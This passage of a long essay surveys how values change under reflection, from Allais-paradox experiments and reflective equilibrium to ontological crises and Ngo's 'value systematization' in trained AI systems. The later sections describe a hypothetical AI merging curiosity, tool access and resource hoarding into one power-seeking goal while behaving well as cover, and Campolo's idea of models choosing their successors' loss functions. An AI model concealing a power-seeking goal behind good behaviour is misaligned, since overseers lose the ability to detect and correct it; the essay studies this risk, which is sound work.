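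In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people similar choices with imaginary money. Those who had violated the axiom then read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it. When they chose again, violation was still the most common pattern. Experimenters later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. Sixty people violated the axiom before reading an argument. Afterward, 32 of them switched to obeying it, but 33 others switched to violating it, leaving 61 violations.

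Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a result closer to Savage's. They first showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules from decision theory, including transitivity and independence. The rules appeared as diagrams with coloured circles in place of the gambles. For each rule, people could let it choose for them or make the choice themselves, and the decision could affect their payment. On average, about 85% let the rule choose. To check that people weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw, they also offered the reverse of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A", and only about 11% accepted those.

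The same people then chose between gambles that the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, and the difference was not significant. Finally, the participants saw each rule they had accepted next to their own choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. Nielsen and Rehbeck later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, using only independence and its reverse.

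| Rule | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| All six reversed rules | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Reversed independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

When people in the laboratory resolved a conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted by changing just one of them, they changed the choices nearly four times as often as they dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards. People who had accepted a reversed rule were more likely to drop it than to obey it, which supports this conclusion.

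The evidence is much better for transitivity than for independence. In the laboratory, people left nearly half of their conflicts with independence unresolved. Online, they changed their choices to fit reversed independence as often as to fit the real axiom, although hardly anyone would defend the reverse. Some may have been deferring to whatever rule was on the screen. People who scored below average on a test of careful thinking changed their choices about twice as often as they dropped the axiom, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. If reflection supported changing the choice, we would expect the higher scorers to favor doing so more than the lower scorers did.

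Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement with Slovic and Tversky. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes experiments that first ask people to endorse a rule in the abstract, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, from those that confront people directly. Someone who has just endorsed a rule may feel she ought to stand by it. Slovic and Tversky also gave people who had obeyed the axiom an argument for breaking it, and many found it persuasive.

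The conflicts that people left unresolved also cast some doubt on the idea that we naturally move towards equilibrium. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that people left them because of fatigue. In a version where people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, the share of conflicts they left unresolved rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last. An agent may therefore stop revising because it is tired, and someone who sees only that it stopped could mistake this for equilibrium.

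### Starting from bad judgments

If the initial judgments are bad, making them fit together may only make them more systematic. For example, the official who thinks that only homeowners' losses matter might start with this principle and four verdicts that follow from it. Account, systematicity and faithfulness would then all be 1 from the beginning, so he would get a total of 1 without changing anything. That is higher than the 0.996 his colleague finished with after she worried about the nursing home and changed her mind.

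In *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, Baumberger and Brun hold that a coherent position isn't enough for reflective equilibrium. They build on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's view that initial commitments help justify later ones because they have some credibility of their own. This requirement would rule out the official's position if his verdicts had no such credibility, but they presumably seem credible to him, so he needs some way to find out that they aren't.

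In the wide version of the method, a person's background theories can include an explanation of where his verdicts came from. If he learns that only homeowners spoke at the meetings he attended throughout his career, he has a reason to trust his verdicts less, even though they agree perfectly. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) gives the example of a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then discovers that someone gave her a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but she no longer has any justification for it.

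Evolutionary debunking arguments claim that natural selection shaped our values without regard to whether they were correct. Local versions target particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolution undermines our reasons for favouring ourselves but leaves impartial benevolence intact, and other philosophers have targeted retribution and the preference for our own species. Someone seeking a wide reflective equilibrium can use these arguments to decide how much weight to give a judgment before adjusting her judgments and principles to fit each other. If she finds that she favours people on her own side of a river only because selection favoured loyalty to one's group, she can give that judgment less weight.

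Global debunking arguments target all moral values at once and are harder for the method to accommodate. Sharon Street argues that knowing moral truths would not have helped our ancestors reproduce, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the values that natural selection gave us matched truths that hold independently of what anyone thinks. If she is right, every initial judgment is suspect, and making the judgments agree can't repair them because they all come from the same unreliable source.

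Some philosophers reply that the argument proves too much, because it would also discredit many beliefs outside morality. Dale and Saad mention another reply: when an argument threatens a very large share of our beliefs, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to rebuild those beliefs. That second reply seems fair against the global version, but it does little to protect a single value, such as loyalty to one side of the river. The global version also gives no guidance about what to change. We can't even fall back on "do whatever the true moral theory says", because choosing that standard is an equally suspect value judgment.

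Street herself concludes that moral facts depend on our attitudes. Etiquette does too, and nobody thinks its history debunks it, because different attitudes would have made different manners correct. If Street is right, starting from the attitudes we have is no longer a weakness of the method, but agents with different starting attitudes could end up with different moral facts.

Dale and Saad focus mainly on what debunking means for AI alignment, and they point out that a debunking argument can matter there even if it is unsound. An engineer who finds it plausible has reason to doubt the values she planned to build in, and an AI system that accepted it might abandon the values it had. Giving a system people's idealised values, those they would have after specified improvements in their information and reasoning, doesn't avoid the problem if the improvements leave the debunked values in place.

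### More than one equilibrium

Even good initial judgments may not lead to a single answer. Suppose the colleague considers a second principle, that help should go first to those least able to leave. Her initial judgments are that help should go to the hospital before the warehouse, an apartment block before a hospice, and the nursing home before Mill Street. Both principles imply the first judgment. Saving the most lives implies the second and contradicts the third, while helping those least able to leave does the opposite.

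With the same weights as before, each principle by itself has a total of 0.964, higher than any other theory, so the procedure picks one of the two at random. She reverses her verdict on the nursing home if it picks the first principle, and on the apartment block if it picks the second. Either way she ends in a full equilibrium with a total of 0.996, but who gets the money depends on the random pick.

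One more verdict could break this tie. If she also put another crowded building before another small hospice, the second principle would contradict two of her verdicts and the first would contradict only one. Beisbart and colleagues give a similar example, in which reversing one of five initial commitments leaves one best state instead of two. She can therefore reasonably treat a tie as a sign that she should look at more cases before settling on a principle.

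Different people's equilibria are harder to bring together. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the procedure can reach every state that has the highest possible total for some set of initial commitments, since an agent can start with the commitments that belong to that state. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated communities whose members were each certain to reach an equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how the members deliberated, it was surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

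People can also disagree because they weigh the three measures differently, as the colleague would if faithfulness counted for more than account. Beisbart and colleagues consider whether the method should prescribe the weights, let them vary with the topic, or leave them to the agent. Leaving them to the agent describes more of the ways people change their minds, but Beisbart and colleagues admit that it makes the method look arbitrary. The choice also affects an old complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, since giving faithfulness more weight keeps an agent closer to where she began.

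Defenders can reasonably say that several equilibria are still far fewer than all the positions someone might hold, and that two people may each be justified in different views. But this is little help to a council that has one budget and must settle on one view. The model also keeps its list of sentences fixed, so the colleague can't respond to a tie by distinguishing nursing-home residents who could leave by bus within an hour from those who could not be moved at all.

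## Refining values by drawing finer distinctions

The flood planner's colleague might decide that only the nursing-home residents who could not be moved need the money, and that Mill Street can have the rest. To decide this, she has to consider those residents separately from the others in the home. Value refinement means splitting a coarsely described option into finer ones in this way and evaluating each.

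London and Mohseni ask when an agent who could act now should stop and refine first. In their model, which builds on Jeffrey and Bolker's framework, the agent starts with an act A, such as "repair the levee", and thinks of a distinction she hadn't considered, such as whether the work finishes before or after the spring floods. She then replaces A with two finer acts and gives each its own utility.

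She doesn't know in advance what she will find, so they give her a probability distribution over the possible results. The refinement reflection principle is their requirement that A's present utility match its expected utility after a closer look:

U(A) = expected value of [q × u1 + (1 - q) × u2]

Here u1 and u2 are the utilities of the finer acts, and q is the probability that doing A would mean doing the first. A second condition is that she thinks u1 and u2 might differ.

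Suppose repairing the levee is her best plan and is worth 5. She thinks there is an even chance that the timing makes no difference, so that both versions are worth 5. Otherwise one version is worth 8 and the other 2, and a plain order to repair the levee would be equally likely to produce either. The principle holds, since 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2) = 5. But once she has drawn the distinction she can order the better version, so the expected value of her best option is

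0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.5

London and Mohseni prove that costless refinement of a best act always has positive expected value. When an agent splits an act into two versions, she expects their average value to equal the value she already assigns to the act. The larger of two numbers is never below their average, and is above it whenever they differ, so she expects the better version to be worth more than the original act. The theorem doesn't extend to every act. If stocking supplies is worth 3 and no version of it could be worth more than 4, splitting it is pointless while she has a plan worth 5.

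When every refinement takes the same effort, the rule is to continue as long as the next one is expected to gain at least as much as that effort is worth. If successive refinements would gain 1.5, 0.6 and 0.2, and the effort for each is worth 0.5, an agent should make two, for a net gain of 1.1. The rule assumes that each gain is smaller than the one before and that the gains shrink towards zero, which isn't always true. If the first distinction would gain only 0.2 but lead to a second that gains 3, an agent following the rule would never start, and would miss a net gain of 2.2.

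### Conflicts that refinement can remove

Refinement can also help an agent whose values conflict and who has no settled weights for them, as in Levi's account. Suppose a donor pays for whatever the planner chooses, so that only homes and safety matter. The levee scored 10 for homes and 5 for safety, and evacuation scored 0 and 10, so neither was better on both. Now she splits the levee plan by timing:

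| Plan | Homes | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Levee finished before spring | 10 | 11 |
| Levee finished after spring | 10 | 1 |
| Evacuation | 0 | 10 |

The undivided plan scored 5 for safety because she had assumed a 40% chance of an early finish. The early repair beats evacuation on both values, so she can choose it without deciding how much safety a home is worth.

London and Mohseni prove that refinement has some probability of revealing such an option, provided that the agent's uncertainty allows for one. They consider this a mild condition, because an agent would have to know a great deal about her options to rule one out. But the probability can be tiny, and each additional value makes such an option harder to find. If the donor withdrew, for example, the early repair would also have to cost no more than supplies to be best on every value.

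In their example of a conflict between people, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both claim it. As long as they think only about how much of it each will get, one's gain is the other's loss. Then they realise that the arborist wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind, for pastries. If half the orange was worth 0.5 to each, giving the arborist the seeds and the baker the rind is worth 1 to each. The more their preferences about the parts differ, the more they gain from dividing the orange this way, and they gain nothing if they value the parts in the same proportions.

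London and Mohseni offer a general theorem for such cases, using John Nash's bargaining solution, which selects the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains. Their proof relies on the claim that neither side ever gets less under Nash's solution when more deals become possible, which isn't always true. Suppose Nash's solution selects a deal that gives each side a gain of 0.75, and then a new deal becomes possible that gives the first side 1 and the second 0.7. The product rises from about 0.56 to 0.7, so Nash's solution now selects the new deal, and the second side loses 0.05. The theorem may still be true in the setting they describe, but it needs a different proof. The example of the orange doesn't depend on the theorem.

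They also argue that refinement can benefit both players, on average, in games where one player's gain was originally the other's loss. They exclude games like chess, whose rules keep the players opposed. They measure the gain at the equilibrium that is best for the two players together, which the players may not reach.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only if the agent can carry out the finer acts. "We repair the levee" also splits into "we repair the levee and it holds" and "we repair the levee and it fails", which earlier had utilities of 10 and -6. The planner can't choose between these because she doesn't control whether the levee holds. An engineer's report on the levee could still help her, but she would then be learning about the world rather than refining her values. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, under standard conditions, free evidence about the world never lowers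 a rational agent's expected utility. London and Mohseni present their theorem as the counterpart for values.

A less obvious assumption is that the agent's finer judgments are better than her coarse ones. Suppose the two versions of the levee plan are equally good, both worth 5, but on closer inspection she would mistakenly rate one 8 and the other 2. Her ratings still average 5, so the reflection principle is satisfied. Under the theorem this is a gain of 3, because the gain is calculated from the utilities she will assign after refining, but the plan she picks is no better than before. Refinement also would not correct the values of the official who counts only homeowners' losses.

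The agent must also already be coherent enough to have a utility function and a best act. The planner with circular preferences has neither. Refinement might still help her by luck. Suppose thrift counts again, both versions of the levee plan score 0 for it, and she decides each pair by the largest difference in score. She then prefers the early repair to every other plan. But she still has her old cycle among the late repair, evacuation and supplies, which leaves her without a best plan if the builders can't finish by spring. The theorem gives coherent agents a reason to refine, without showing how to repair contradictory preferences.

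### Becoming aware of new possibilities

Philosophers and economists have studied how someone can have expectations about distinctions she hasn't thought of yet. They call this topic awareness growth, and have studied it mostly for beliefs. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish two kinds, refinement and expansion. Suppose someone knows that the local cinema is showing a French or German film. She refines her possibilities when she realises that the language could be easy or difficult. If she had considered only thrillers and comedies, she expands them when she realises that the film could be a drama.

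The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed the best-known rule for such cases, reverse Bayesianism. It requires the ratios between a person's old probabilities to stay the same. If the filmgoer thought German twice as likely as French, she should still think so after either realisation. The philosopher Richard Bradley endorses the rule because he wants belief change to be conservative, meaning that when the filmgoer considers only the possibilities she already knew about, her new probabilities should match her old ones.

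Steele and Stefánsson object that a new possibility can be relevant to the old ones. Once the filmgoer notices that the language could be easy or difficult, she may reflect that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and expect it to be easy. Since she associates easy language with thrillers, a thriller now seems more likely to her relative to a comedy. In another example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house after she said she was working late, and becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they were planning a surprise party, which hadn't occurred to him. An affair now seems less likely to him relative to their just being good friends.

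A defender of the rule could reply that the filmgoer should have expected an easy film all along and is only correcting sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she couldn't have made the inference before she noticed that films differ in this way. That seems right, so reverse Bayesianism seems too strict as a general rule, though it may be fine when the new possibilities are irrelevant to the old ones.

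Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* defends a weaker principle for people who expect their awareness to grow. It requires a person's present probability for something to equal the average of the probabilities she thinks she might give it later. Suppose she gives sunshine 0.4, cloud 0.4, and 0.2 to some kind of weather she hasn't thought of. She thinks that once she has identified it, she is equally likely to give sunshine 0.6 and cloud 0.2 or the reverse. Both averages are 0.4, so she satisfies the principle, even though she is certain that the ratio between sunshine and cloud will change. If she were instead certain that she would later lower sunshine to 0.3, she would violate it. She would pay 40 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the day is sunny, then sell it back for 30 cents.

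They defend a similar principle for preferences. If a person prefers the beach to staying at home, she shouldn't predict that she will prefer staying at home once she is aware of more. If she did, she would be willing to pay now to prevent herself from acting on a better understanding later. They contrast her with a man who has a vasectomy while he still remembers the sleepless nights that come with small children. It may be reasonable for him to bind himself, because he will remember those nights less clearly later.

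The refinement reflection principle applies the same idea to utilities. London and Mohseni don't require reverse Bayesianism, because they let the probability of an act change when the agent refines it. They hold that their approach satisfies both of Steele and Stefánsson's principles. In the levee example, the planner expects a repair to be worth 5 on average before and after refinement, so she doesn't predict that it will fall below an evacuation worth 4.5. She predicts only that she may find a version of the repair that is better than either.

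But Steele and Stefánsson take a person's basic values as given, and they exempt experiences that might transform those values. Their arguments therefore support the reflection principle when the planner is finding out what her existing values imply about an option, but much less if visiting the nursing home would make her care about something new.

Other philosophers disagree about whether awareness growth needs special rules. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox Bayesian theory can already accommodate it by treating it as refinement. Roussos (2024) argues in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that we need an account of how the set of possibilities changes before we can state a rule for extending beliefs to the new set.

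### Values about things that turn out not to exist

In the examples so far, the agent's old options remain under the new description, since an early repair is still a repair. The harder case is an agent that replaces its whole model of the world. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, as in classical physics. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer work out how well it is doing. This is an ontological crisis, in which an agent's utility function refers to states or objects that its new model lacks.

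De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and using the old utilities. The translation can be uncertain. If a new state corresponds to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3, its utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities. Designers could also avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which remain available whatever the agent believes. De Blanc rejects this because designers want changes in the world, and an agent that values readings may tamper with its sensors.

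To find a translation, he looks for two maps, one from new states to old and one from old states to new. With both, the agent can use either model to imitate the other. For example, it can translate a new state into the old model, predict what an action will do there, and translate the prediction back. He chooses the maps that make these imitations as accurate as possible, both for the results of actions and for sensor readings. He measures the errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

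He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor with four squares and discovers that the corridor has five. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best of ten computer searches, each end of the new corridor corresponded to the same end of the old one, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle square was split about evenly between the old second and third. The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as we would expect.

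The middle square would be a bigger problem if the agent cared about it. If the old second square had been worth 6 and the old third square 2, the method would give the new middle square a value of about 4, as though it were a gamble between those two squares. But the old model left this place out, so the agent's old values don't support 4 or any other number.

de Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and the same sensors and actions, and the computation becomes impractical for large ones. It also has a limitation that more computing power wouldn't remove. The translation depends only on how states behave and what the agent can observe, so it can't preserve a value that depends on anything else. If an agent prefers an original painting to a copy that it can never tell apart from the original, a translation that swaps the two scores just as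 well as one that doesn't.

*Ontology identification* examines the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which looks much easier to define than most human values. In its example, the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and they define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also build a program that can consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms. The program's simplest explanation of quantum experiments is then that a giant computer, made of such atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the program's camera shows. The program would try to make diamonds in the world outside that imaginary computer and would assign no value to diamonds in ours.

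A sensible agent would instead decide that a carbon atom is a six-proton nucleus with its electrons, and keep making diamonds. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends the general default that new theories about what things are made of shouldn't change what we value. In a discussion titled *Which values are stable under ontology*, one contributor points out that people didn't stop valuing each other when they learned they were made of atoms. To apply this default, however, the agent has to find the carbon atoms, or the people, in its new model.

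In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result about when this is possible for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations but may explain them with different concepts. Each agent's concept must account for everything the two sets have in common, so that once we know its value, one set provides no further information about the other. Alice can then be sure that her concept is computable from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if each set of observations alone determines hers.

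One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any large part of the gas, and once we know it, observing one part gives us no more information about another part far away. The parts therefore have the temperature in common, and any concept of Bob's that accounts for everything they have in common must include it. The condition is also necessary, because Bob could use either the first or the second set of observations as his concept, so Alice's concept has to be computable from either set alone.

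An agent that values temperature could therefore survive the change to quantum physics, as long as both models make the same predictions about the gas. But Wentworth and Lorell note that concepts satisfying these conditions don't always exist, even approximately. Many things people value seem unlikely to satisfy them. Any part of a gas is enough to estimate its temperature, but one conversation may be the only evidence that a resident consented to leave her home. The guarantee also covers only observations on which the two models agree, and agents tend to adopt new models because the old ones made wrong predictions.

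Even an agent that finds its old concepts in the new model may have to make new value judgments. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The diamond maker's programmers never decided whether it counts as carbon, because they didn't know about neutrons. *Ontology identification* compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of people's mental abilities. The diamond maker could ask its programmers about carbon-14, unless its definition of a programmer also refers to indivisible atoms.

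## Value change through learning and reasoning

The diamond maker had to revise its values because it adopted a new theory of matter. An evaluation function can also change while the agent's theory of the world stays the same. The clearest case is a game-playing program that makes its scores agree with each other. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that scored positions with a weighted formula, much as Shannon had proposed for chess. Samuel's program adjusted the weights itself as it played. It scored each position twice, once directly from the formula and once by looking several moves ahead. The look-ahead score is usually more accurate because it accounts for pieces that are about to be captured. When the two scores differed, the program changed its weights to bring the direct score closer to the look-ahead score.

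Richard Sutton, who later proposed the reward hypothesis, developed this idea into temporal-difference learning in the 1980s. The basic rule is

new score = old score + step size × (look-ahead score - old score)

If a position has a score of 0.6, looking ahead gives a score of 0.8, and the step size is 0.5, the new score is 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.8 - 0.6) = 0.7. The scores are coherent over time once updates stop changing them, because a position's score is then no longer expected to rise or fall as the game continues.

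Scores can be coherent in this way and still be useless. If a program gives every position 0.5, looking ahead also gives 0.5, so the scores never change. Samuel recognised this danger and gave the number of pieces a large weight that the program couldn't alter. The usual solution today is to fix the scores of finished games at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Suppose every other position starts at 0.5, and the program wins by moving from position A to position B and then to victory. With the same step size, B rises to 0.75 in the first such game. In the second, A rises to 0.625 because B now scores 0.75. Over many games, the fixed scores at the end affect earlier and earlier positions.

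The rules of checkers determine what counts as winning, and learning only improves the program's estimates of who will win. If the flood planner comes to care less about people's homes, she is changing what she values rather than correcting an estimate, and she has no outcome, like the result of a game, to check the change against.

### Replacing several values with a simpler one

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023) proposes value systematization as one way that final values might become more coherent. In this process, an agent learns to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo compares this to how physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest moral example is utilitarianism, whose followers start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but come to care mainly about total welfare, which accounts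 for many of those intuitions.

This can change what a person does as well as how she describes her values. Suppose the planner's colleague values keeping promises to residents, letting people stay in their homes, and keeping the old market open. She then decides that all of these matter only because they make residents better off. If she later calculates that breaking a promise to one street would improve residents' lives overall, her only reason to keep it under her new values is the trouble that broken promises cause.

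Ngo describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, by which he means preserving existing values. These resemble the systematicity and faithfulness that Beisbart and colleagues scored in their model of reflective equilibrium. People vary in how much they care about simplicity. Hardly anyone tries to derive their taste in food from one principle, and most people reject utilitarianism because they would have to give up too much of what they value.

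The habit of deriving every moral verdict from one broad principle varies between cultures. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told twelve groups of people stories about disgusting acts that harmed nobody. Students at the University of Pennsylvania were the only group in which a majority (73%) tolerated the act in a story about a man and a dead chicken, usually because nobody got hurt. When Haidt asked working-class adults a few blocks away why the act was wrong, many were baffled that he needed a reason. The habit may therefore owe a lot to education, so it is risky to assume that other kinds of mind will share it.

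### Why trained systems might do the same

Ngo nevertheless expects some systematization in neural networks, the kind of program behind language models. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency because it helps the network handle new cases. Ngo sums up value systematization as "grokking values". In grokking, a network stops improving on its training examples, but more training then makes it much better on examples it hasn't seen. The standard explanation is that the network has learned a simpler rule that applies more widely.

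Reasoning could add to this pressure. If developers reward a system for describing its intentions accurately before each task, it may come to favour intentions it can explain and justify quickly. It might also think about how to trade off its goals in an unfamiliar situation, and further training could then build its conclusions into the network.

Some pressures also work against systematization. Training changes a network in small steps, and developers have reason to avoid abrupt shifts that would make a system unreliable. Ngo thinks early AI systems may systematize less than people do because their networks are larger than human brains and learn from more data, so they have less need to simplify. Values can also become narrower, which he calls concretization. For example, a system that has learned to acquire resources might come to value only money after training in which money is the only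 resource.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models make more coherent choices. This is consistent with Ngo's prediction but is weak evidence for it, because a utility function that fits choices well can still be complicated, and nobody has shown that a single broad value underlies the function. Ngo agrees that the idea is very speculative.

He worries about which values would survive. He expects a capable AI system to begin with a mixture of values that earned it high reward in training. Its users would approve of some, such as honesty and obedience. They would approve of others, such as curiosity and gaining access to more tools, only in certain contexts. They would dislike the rest, such as hoarding resources or appearing trustworthy when it isn't, but reward them by mistake. At first this mixture might be fairly safe, since seizing power would conflict with many of the values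 in it. But the system could come to treat curiosity, access to tools and hoarding as special cases of gaining power over the world. It would then have one broad goal that its users never wanted, and the values that conflicted with seizing power might have lost most of their influence.

The result could also be good, since obedience and human morality might combine into doing what people would have wanted under idealised conditions. But Ngo thinks the outcome would be hard to predict and to detect, because the system might keep behaving well as a means to its new goal. The change might not happen until after training. He compares this to a politician who promises to govern well and only thinks seriously about what she wants to do with power once she has it.

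### Whether simplicity would win

A reader of Ngo's essay asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value W instead. If W summarises the other three, the reader argued, the agent can use W as a shortcut and check from time to time that it is still getting X, Y and Z. The reader added that the agent would replace them only if its desire for simplicity outweighed all three, and that a desire that strong would favour having no values at all, since that is simplest.

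The reader offered another explanation for why people's values seem to become broader. Someone who cares only about her friends Alice and Bob might work on national policy and find it convenient to aim for a stronger economy. An ideal agent would remember that the economy matters only for its effect on Alice and Bob, but people forget such things and over time start to value the means for its own sake.

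Ngo agrees that this probably happens, but thinks the main cause is that our existing values are badly defined. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms suited their surroundings. The theory of evolution changed the idea itself, because people realised that the old version didn't make much sense. Similarly, someone with rules against lying and against betraying friends may have no way to decide what to do when the rules conflict, or what exactly counts as a lie. A broader value can settle both questions, but it will change some of their earlier judgments. Ngo expects highly capable agents to notice when parts of their thinking don't make sense and to correct them.

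The reader replied that such a person does choose in the end, so we can model her as maximising a weighted sum of two utility functions, one for honesty and one for loyalty. Suppose telling the truth scores 6 for honesty and 0 for loyalty, and keeping quiet scores 0 and 5. With equal weights, she tells the truth. If loyalty counts for a quarter more, keeping quiet scores 6.25 and she says nothing. Ngo objects that this only moves the conflict into the choice of weights, which her rules don't determine and which matter most when the rules clash.

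He is right about that, but it shows only that she needs some way to set the weights, not that she needs fewer values. An agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum of its values can't be money-pumped, however many values it has, so coherence among its choices creates no pressure to replace those values with a single one. Ngo's final position is suitably conditional. He expects systematization to the extent that an agent values simplicity, or has an incomplete picture of the world and wants its preferences to be well defined across many situations. Both conditions include a higher-order preference, and it is an open question how strong that preference would be in a trained system.

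Another reader asked why conflicts between values need a solution, when people routinely follow whichever value feels stronger at the time. One of Ngo's examples suggests an answer. Some people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from several people onto one, but wrong to push a person in front of the trolley to stop it. If they also believe that it makes no moral difference whether someone uses a lever or their hands, then their feelings depend on something they consider irrelevant, which gives them a reason to look for a better rule. Someone who doesn't hold that last belief has no such reason and can go on trusting their feelings.

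### Values that stay tied to context

Some AI researchers think of a trained system's motivations as "shards", separate drives that are activated by different situations and compete to influence what the system does. A shard for honesty might dominate when a user asks a direct question, and one for kindness when the user is upset. If values stay tied to contexts like this, no single goal has to take over.

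Learning might even make values more dependent on context. A commenter on Ngo's essay cited the chess player Josh Waitzkin's account of becoming an expert. Beginners learn fixed values for the pieces, as in Shannon's formula. Stronger players learn that a rook works better with a bishop than with a knight, and then learn exceptions to that, until a piece's value depends on everything around it. Moral skill might develop similarly. When honesty and loyalty conflict, the colleague could note which should take priority in that kind of case. Over the years, she would add many exceptions to her two rules without merging them.

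Someone else objected that chess does have one overriding value, winning. Expert players can tolerate many messy exceptions because they can tell from the results of their games which ones work. The commenter replied that a person's sense that one choice was better than another can guide learning in the same way, whether or not there is an objective result behind it. That seems true of how the learning works, and it explains how someone could build up a consistent set of exceptions. But if her sense of what was better is biased, more practice will only make the bias more detailed.

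Ngo is sympathetic to the shard picture but doubts that it offers much protection. Shards that negotiate can form coalitions that leave others with almost no power, as happens to honesty in the new utilitarian. Little evidence exists yet to decide the matter. Chawla and colleagues found that most of the models they tested follow several orderings, which fits the idea of competing motives, though some of those orderings were only errors about the population of Denver.

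### An agent that revises its own evaluation

In Ngo's account, values often change as a side effect of training. The AI researcher Michele Campolo wants to build agents that change their values deliberately, like the one in *Free agents* that revises the numbers its designer gave it. His motive is moral progress. An agent that only follows its designer's values can't be wiser than the designer, but he thinks an independent reasoner built 500 years ago would have recognised that witch-hunts were terrible.

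On this account, reasoning is a skill that the agent learns because it is useful. Alongside ordinary actions, the agent has "mental" actions, such as copying information into a workspace, altering it, and comparing it with something in memory. It learns through practice which sequences of these actions help it reach states it values. Once it can reason, it can use the same skill to work out what to value. In an environment so simple that thinking never helped, the agent wouldn't learn to reason and would keep its original evaluation forever.

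Campolo sketches how one might try this with a language model. Training minimises a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from what its developers want. One could tell the model its loss function, ask it to suggest another that would produce a more moral model, and train a new model on the suggestion. The new model could then suggest a loss function for its successor. This is a little like Samuel's program improving its scores, but each model would choose the target for the next one, and there would be no equivalent of a finished game to check that choice against.

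Campolo has since described in more detail how an agent might come to identify with its reasoning. He begins with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a wanton, a creature that acts on its desires without caring which of them moves it. Frankfurt counted animals and very young children as wantons. Most people also have second-order volitions, which means they want a particular desire to move them to act. For example, a smoker who wants to quit wants to act on her desire for health rather than her desire for a cigarette.

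Campolo models a wanton as a set of forces, each of which pushes with some strength towards each available action. The wanton takes the action with the largest total. Take a hungry and slightly thirsty animal that finds water while searching a maze for food:

| Force | Keep searching | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 5 | 0 |
| Thirst | 0 | 2 |
| What seems worth doing after reasoning | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 6 |

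It drinks, although its hunger is stronger than its thirst. Without the force of reasoning, it would have kept searching.

An agent with general enough reasoning may eventually notice these forces in itself. It can then ask whether its judgment of what is worth doing could be wrong, and whether it should act on that judgment or on instinct. Campolo expects it to answer with habits of thought learned on other problems, such as estimating its uncertainty and preferring reliable methods. It would conclude that following the most reliable way of working out what is worth doing seems better than letting hunger or habit decide. It would then have a second-order volition and no longer be a wanton.

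### Whether reasoners would agree

None of this makes the agent moral. To get that result, Campolo assumes that some class of reasoning agents, given enough knowledge and time, would agree on what is most worth doing, and that their conclusions would include reducing suffering and promoting wellbeing. He has argued for this elsewhere, and he thinks it deserves exploring even if we can't be confident in it. But most of the moral content comes from this assumption, since without it an agent could endorse its own reasoning just as firmly and conclude that something as arbitrary as the colour yellow matters most.

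Critics of Campolo's proposal think the outcome depends heavily on the agent's starting point. One of them mentioned stories of attempts to teach sociopaths to care about others, in which the sociopaths reportedly learned what other people value and used that knowledge to manipulate them more effectively. These stories aren't strong evidence, but they illustrate how an agent could learn everything about suffering without becoming more inclined to prevent it.

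Campolo points to the spread of liberal values over the centuries as a sign that reasoning pushes people in a common direction. His critics answer that people learn their morals from each other, so agreement may just show that one culture has spread, as Coca-Cola and jeans have. Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it independently, as in the legend that seventy scholars translated the Hebrew Bible into Greek in separate rooms and produced identical texts.

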